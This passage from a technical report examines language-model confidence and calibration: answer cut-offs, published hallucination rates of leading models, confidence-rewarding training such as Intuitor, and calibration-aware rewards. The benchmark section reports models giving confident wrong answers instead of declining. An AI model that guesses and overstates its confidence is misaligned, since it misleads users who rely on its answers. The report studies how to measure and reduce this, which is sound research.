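A cut-off of 0.9 therefore makes sense if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Suppose a system with this cut-off receives 1,000 questions. When the model answers immediately, it has a confidence of 0.95 on 600 questions and 0.50 on 400, and it is perfectly calibrated, so it gets 770 right. With explanations it gets 800 right, but every answer has a confidence of 0.98. The last row keeps the explained answers but replaces their confidence with a calibrated agreement confidence,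 which is 0.95 on 700 questions and 0.45 on 300.

| Confidence used | Released | Right | Wrong | Value if G = 1 and L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, immediate answer | 600 | 570 | 30 | 300 |
| Token probability, explained answer | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | −1,000 |
| Agreement, explained answer | 700 | 665 | 35 | 350 |

The explained answers are more accurate, but filtering them by token probability gives a value below 0, the value of releasing nothing. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 would withhold all 1,000 answers, because each has a probability of 0.98. Recalibration would also withhold them all, because it would lower every probability to 0.80 without separating right answers from wrong ones.

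Real models can come close to this extreme. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from the three Qwen3 models before any fine-tuning. On CommonsenseQA, the final answer had a probability above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of responses. On the safety labels, the range was 94.6% to 99.8%. The largest model was right on about 81% of CommonsenseQA questions, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have released nearly all of its answers, and about one in five of those would have been wrong.

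Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new reasoning's answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and its confidence stayed close to 1. They conclude that when the model produces the final token, it only extracts the conclusion from the text before it. An answer can therefore pass a cut-off on that token's confidence if the reasoning reached a clear conclusion, even if the reasoning was about another question.

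### How often leading models guess

A model can also abstain by itself, by writing that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as follows:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

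These rates measure guessing, based on whether the model answered or declined. They do not use token probabilities, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 counts the same as a wild guess.

A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. The firm publishes a net score as well, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the published figures imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

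| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Fable's net score is higher (67, compared with 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon), but that score subtracts only as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If the penalty were nine times as large, Gemini 4 Argon would score highest.

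The scoring rule also affects whether guessing raises a model's expected score. Under the net score, an answer with probability p of being right adds 2p − 1 points on average, so a model gains by answering only when p is above 0.5. Under plain accuracy, it gains on average from any guess that has a chance of being right. Guessing rates can change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older version of the test.

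### Training a model to be confident

Some training methods deliberately use a model's confidence as a substitute for correctness. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually needs problems with known answers, but rewarding a model for its own confidence removes that need.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a method of this kind called Intuitor. For every token, it measures how far the model's probabilities p are from a uniform distribution U over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

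KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σⱼ ln(V · pⱼ)

This is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on a few. Intuitor uses the resulting score, which it calls self-certainty, as the only reward in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several responses to a question and compares each reward r with the others:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

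Suppose four responses have self-certainties of 12.4, 12.0, 11.8 and 11.8. Their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so training makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely, regardless of which responses are correct. Because each difference from the mean is divided by the standard deviation, differences a hundred times smaller would produce the same advantages.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy, which means putting most of the probability on a few tokens. The paper reports that this reward improved reasoning without external supervision. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites an experiment in which lowering entropy on a single unlabelled example was enough to improve reasoning.

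It may seem strange that a model can improve without learning which answers are right. A simplified example shows how. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, approximate one small training step by this rule, where z is a response, r its reward and η the step size:

p′(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(η · r(z))

With one response per answer, a reward equal to the log-probability of that answer, and η equal to 1, each step squares the probabilities and rescales them. An answer with a probability of 0.60 against a single rival at 0.40 rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. Now suppose a model starts with this 60/40 split on 100 questions, and the more probable answer is right on 70 of them.

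| | Confidence in the more probable answer | Accuracy of a sampled answer | Confidence minus accuracy of the more probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 54% | −0.10 |
| After many steps | nearly 1 | 70% | +0.30 |

Accuracy rises by 16 points because the model stops sampling its less probable answers, which were usually wrong. But on the other 30 questions it now gives the wrong answer nearly every time, with almost complete confidence, and agreement among samples no longer reveals these errors. Accuracy can't rise above 70% in this example because the reward contains no information about which answers are right.

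Published work describes a similar pattern in real training. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, performance rises as entropy falls but levels off once entropy collapses too early. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that optimizing confidence can increasingly detach it from correctness. Minimizing entropy may eventually cause overconfidence and worse reasoning, according to the survey, and the result depends on the model's initial entropy. The survey recommends checking calibration and using an external evaluation, even when neither contributes to the reward.

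Models can become miscalibrated even when training rewards right answers instead of confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. Entropy could still collapse, and models with more severe collapse tended to be more miscalibrated. The paper attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which training makes more likely, and limits it by changing how much these tokens count in training.

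### Training that lowers confidence in wrong answers

A reward can also depend on both confidence and correctness. Guo and colleagues had a model state a confidence p after its answer and gave it a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is c, the expected reward is:

c(2p − p²) − (1 − c)p² = 2cp − p²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence p equals its chance of being correct, c. That maximum is c², so the model also gains by being right more often. On factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 after training, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant confidence equal to the final accuracy would have scored 0.230, so the model's stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent.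 These results concern stated confidence and don't show that the probabilities of the answer tokens became better calibrated.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a warning marker while reasoning. The reward was highest for a right answer without a marker and lowest for a wrong answer without one. The marker and a small classifier that read the model's internal state together triggered a document search for 88.2% of wrong answers, compared with 15.1% before training. Accuracy across six question sets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of this gain probably came from formatting, because the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

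Yaldiz and colleagues tried to calibrate the probability of the answer token itself. Ordinary GRPO failed to do this in their tests because nearly all sampled responses gave the answer token a probability close to 1, leaving hardly any better-calibrated responses to reinforce. Their calibration-aware method uses GRPO for the reasoning tokens and a separate loss for the final answer token. If the answer is right, the loss pushes its probability toward 1. If it is wrong, the loss pushes the probabilities of all K options toward 1/K, because pushing the wrong answer's probability any lower could make the model choose an option that contradicts its own reasoning.

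They trained each model on 500 examples and compared this method with ordinary GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels, after which the model answers without reasoning first. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before | Supervised | GRPO | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0%; 0.210 | 79.1%; 0.088 | 81.8%; 0.170 | 79.2%; 0.129 |
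| OpenBookQA (school science) | 88.4%; 0.107 | 89.8%; 0.048 | 92.8%; 0.067 | 93.7%; 0.019 |
| OpenAI Moderation (safety labels) | 74.1%; 0.243 | 87.5%; 0.053 | 89.0%; 0.110 | 89.6%; 0.071 |
| XSTest (safety labels) | 80.9%; 0.182 | 86.2%; 0.083 | 87.8%; 0.122 | 87.6%; 0.089 |

With GRPO, ECE was nearly equal to the error rate on three of the tests, so the improvement over the original model came from accuracy. The calibration-aware method had a lower ECE than GRPO on every test and similar accuracy on all but CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 2.7 points lower. The gains also appeared on OpenBookQA and XSTest, which were not used in training.

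Supervised fine-tuning still had the lower ECE on three of the four tests, and the targets of the new loss may help to explain this. Suppose that a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong and is right with probability c. The loss is then lowest when its confidence is:

c · 1 + (1 − c) · (1/K) = c + (1 − c)/K

With two options and an accuracy of 80%, the model's confidence would be 0.90 even after perfect training, which is 0.10 too high. Supervised fine-tuning always uses the right label as its target, and its loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. The new method therefore removes only part of the overconfidence, as a trade-off for keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues found that recalibrating the model after this training tended to give the best calibration overall.
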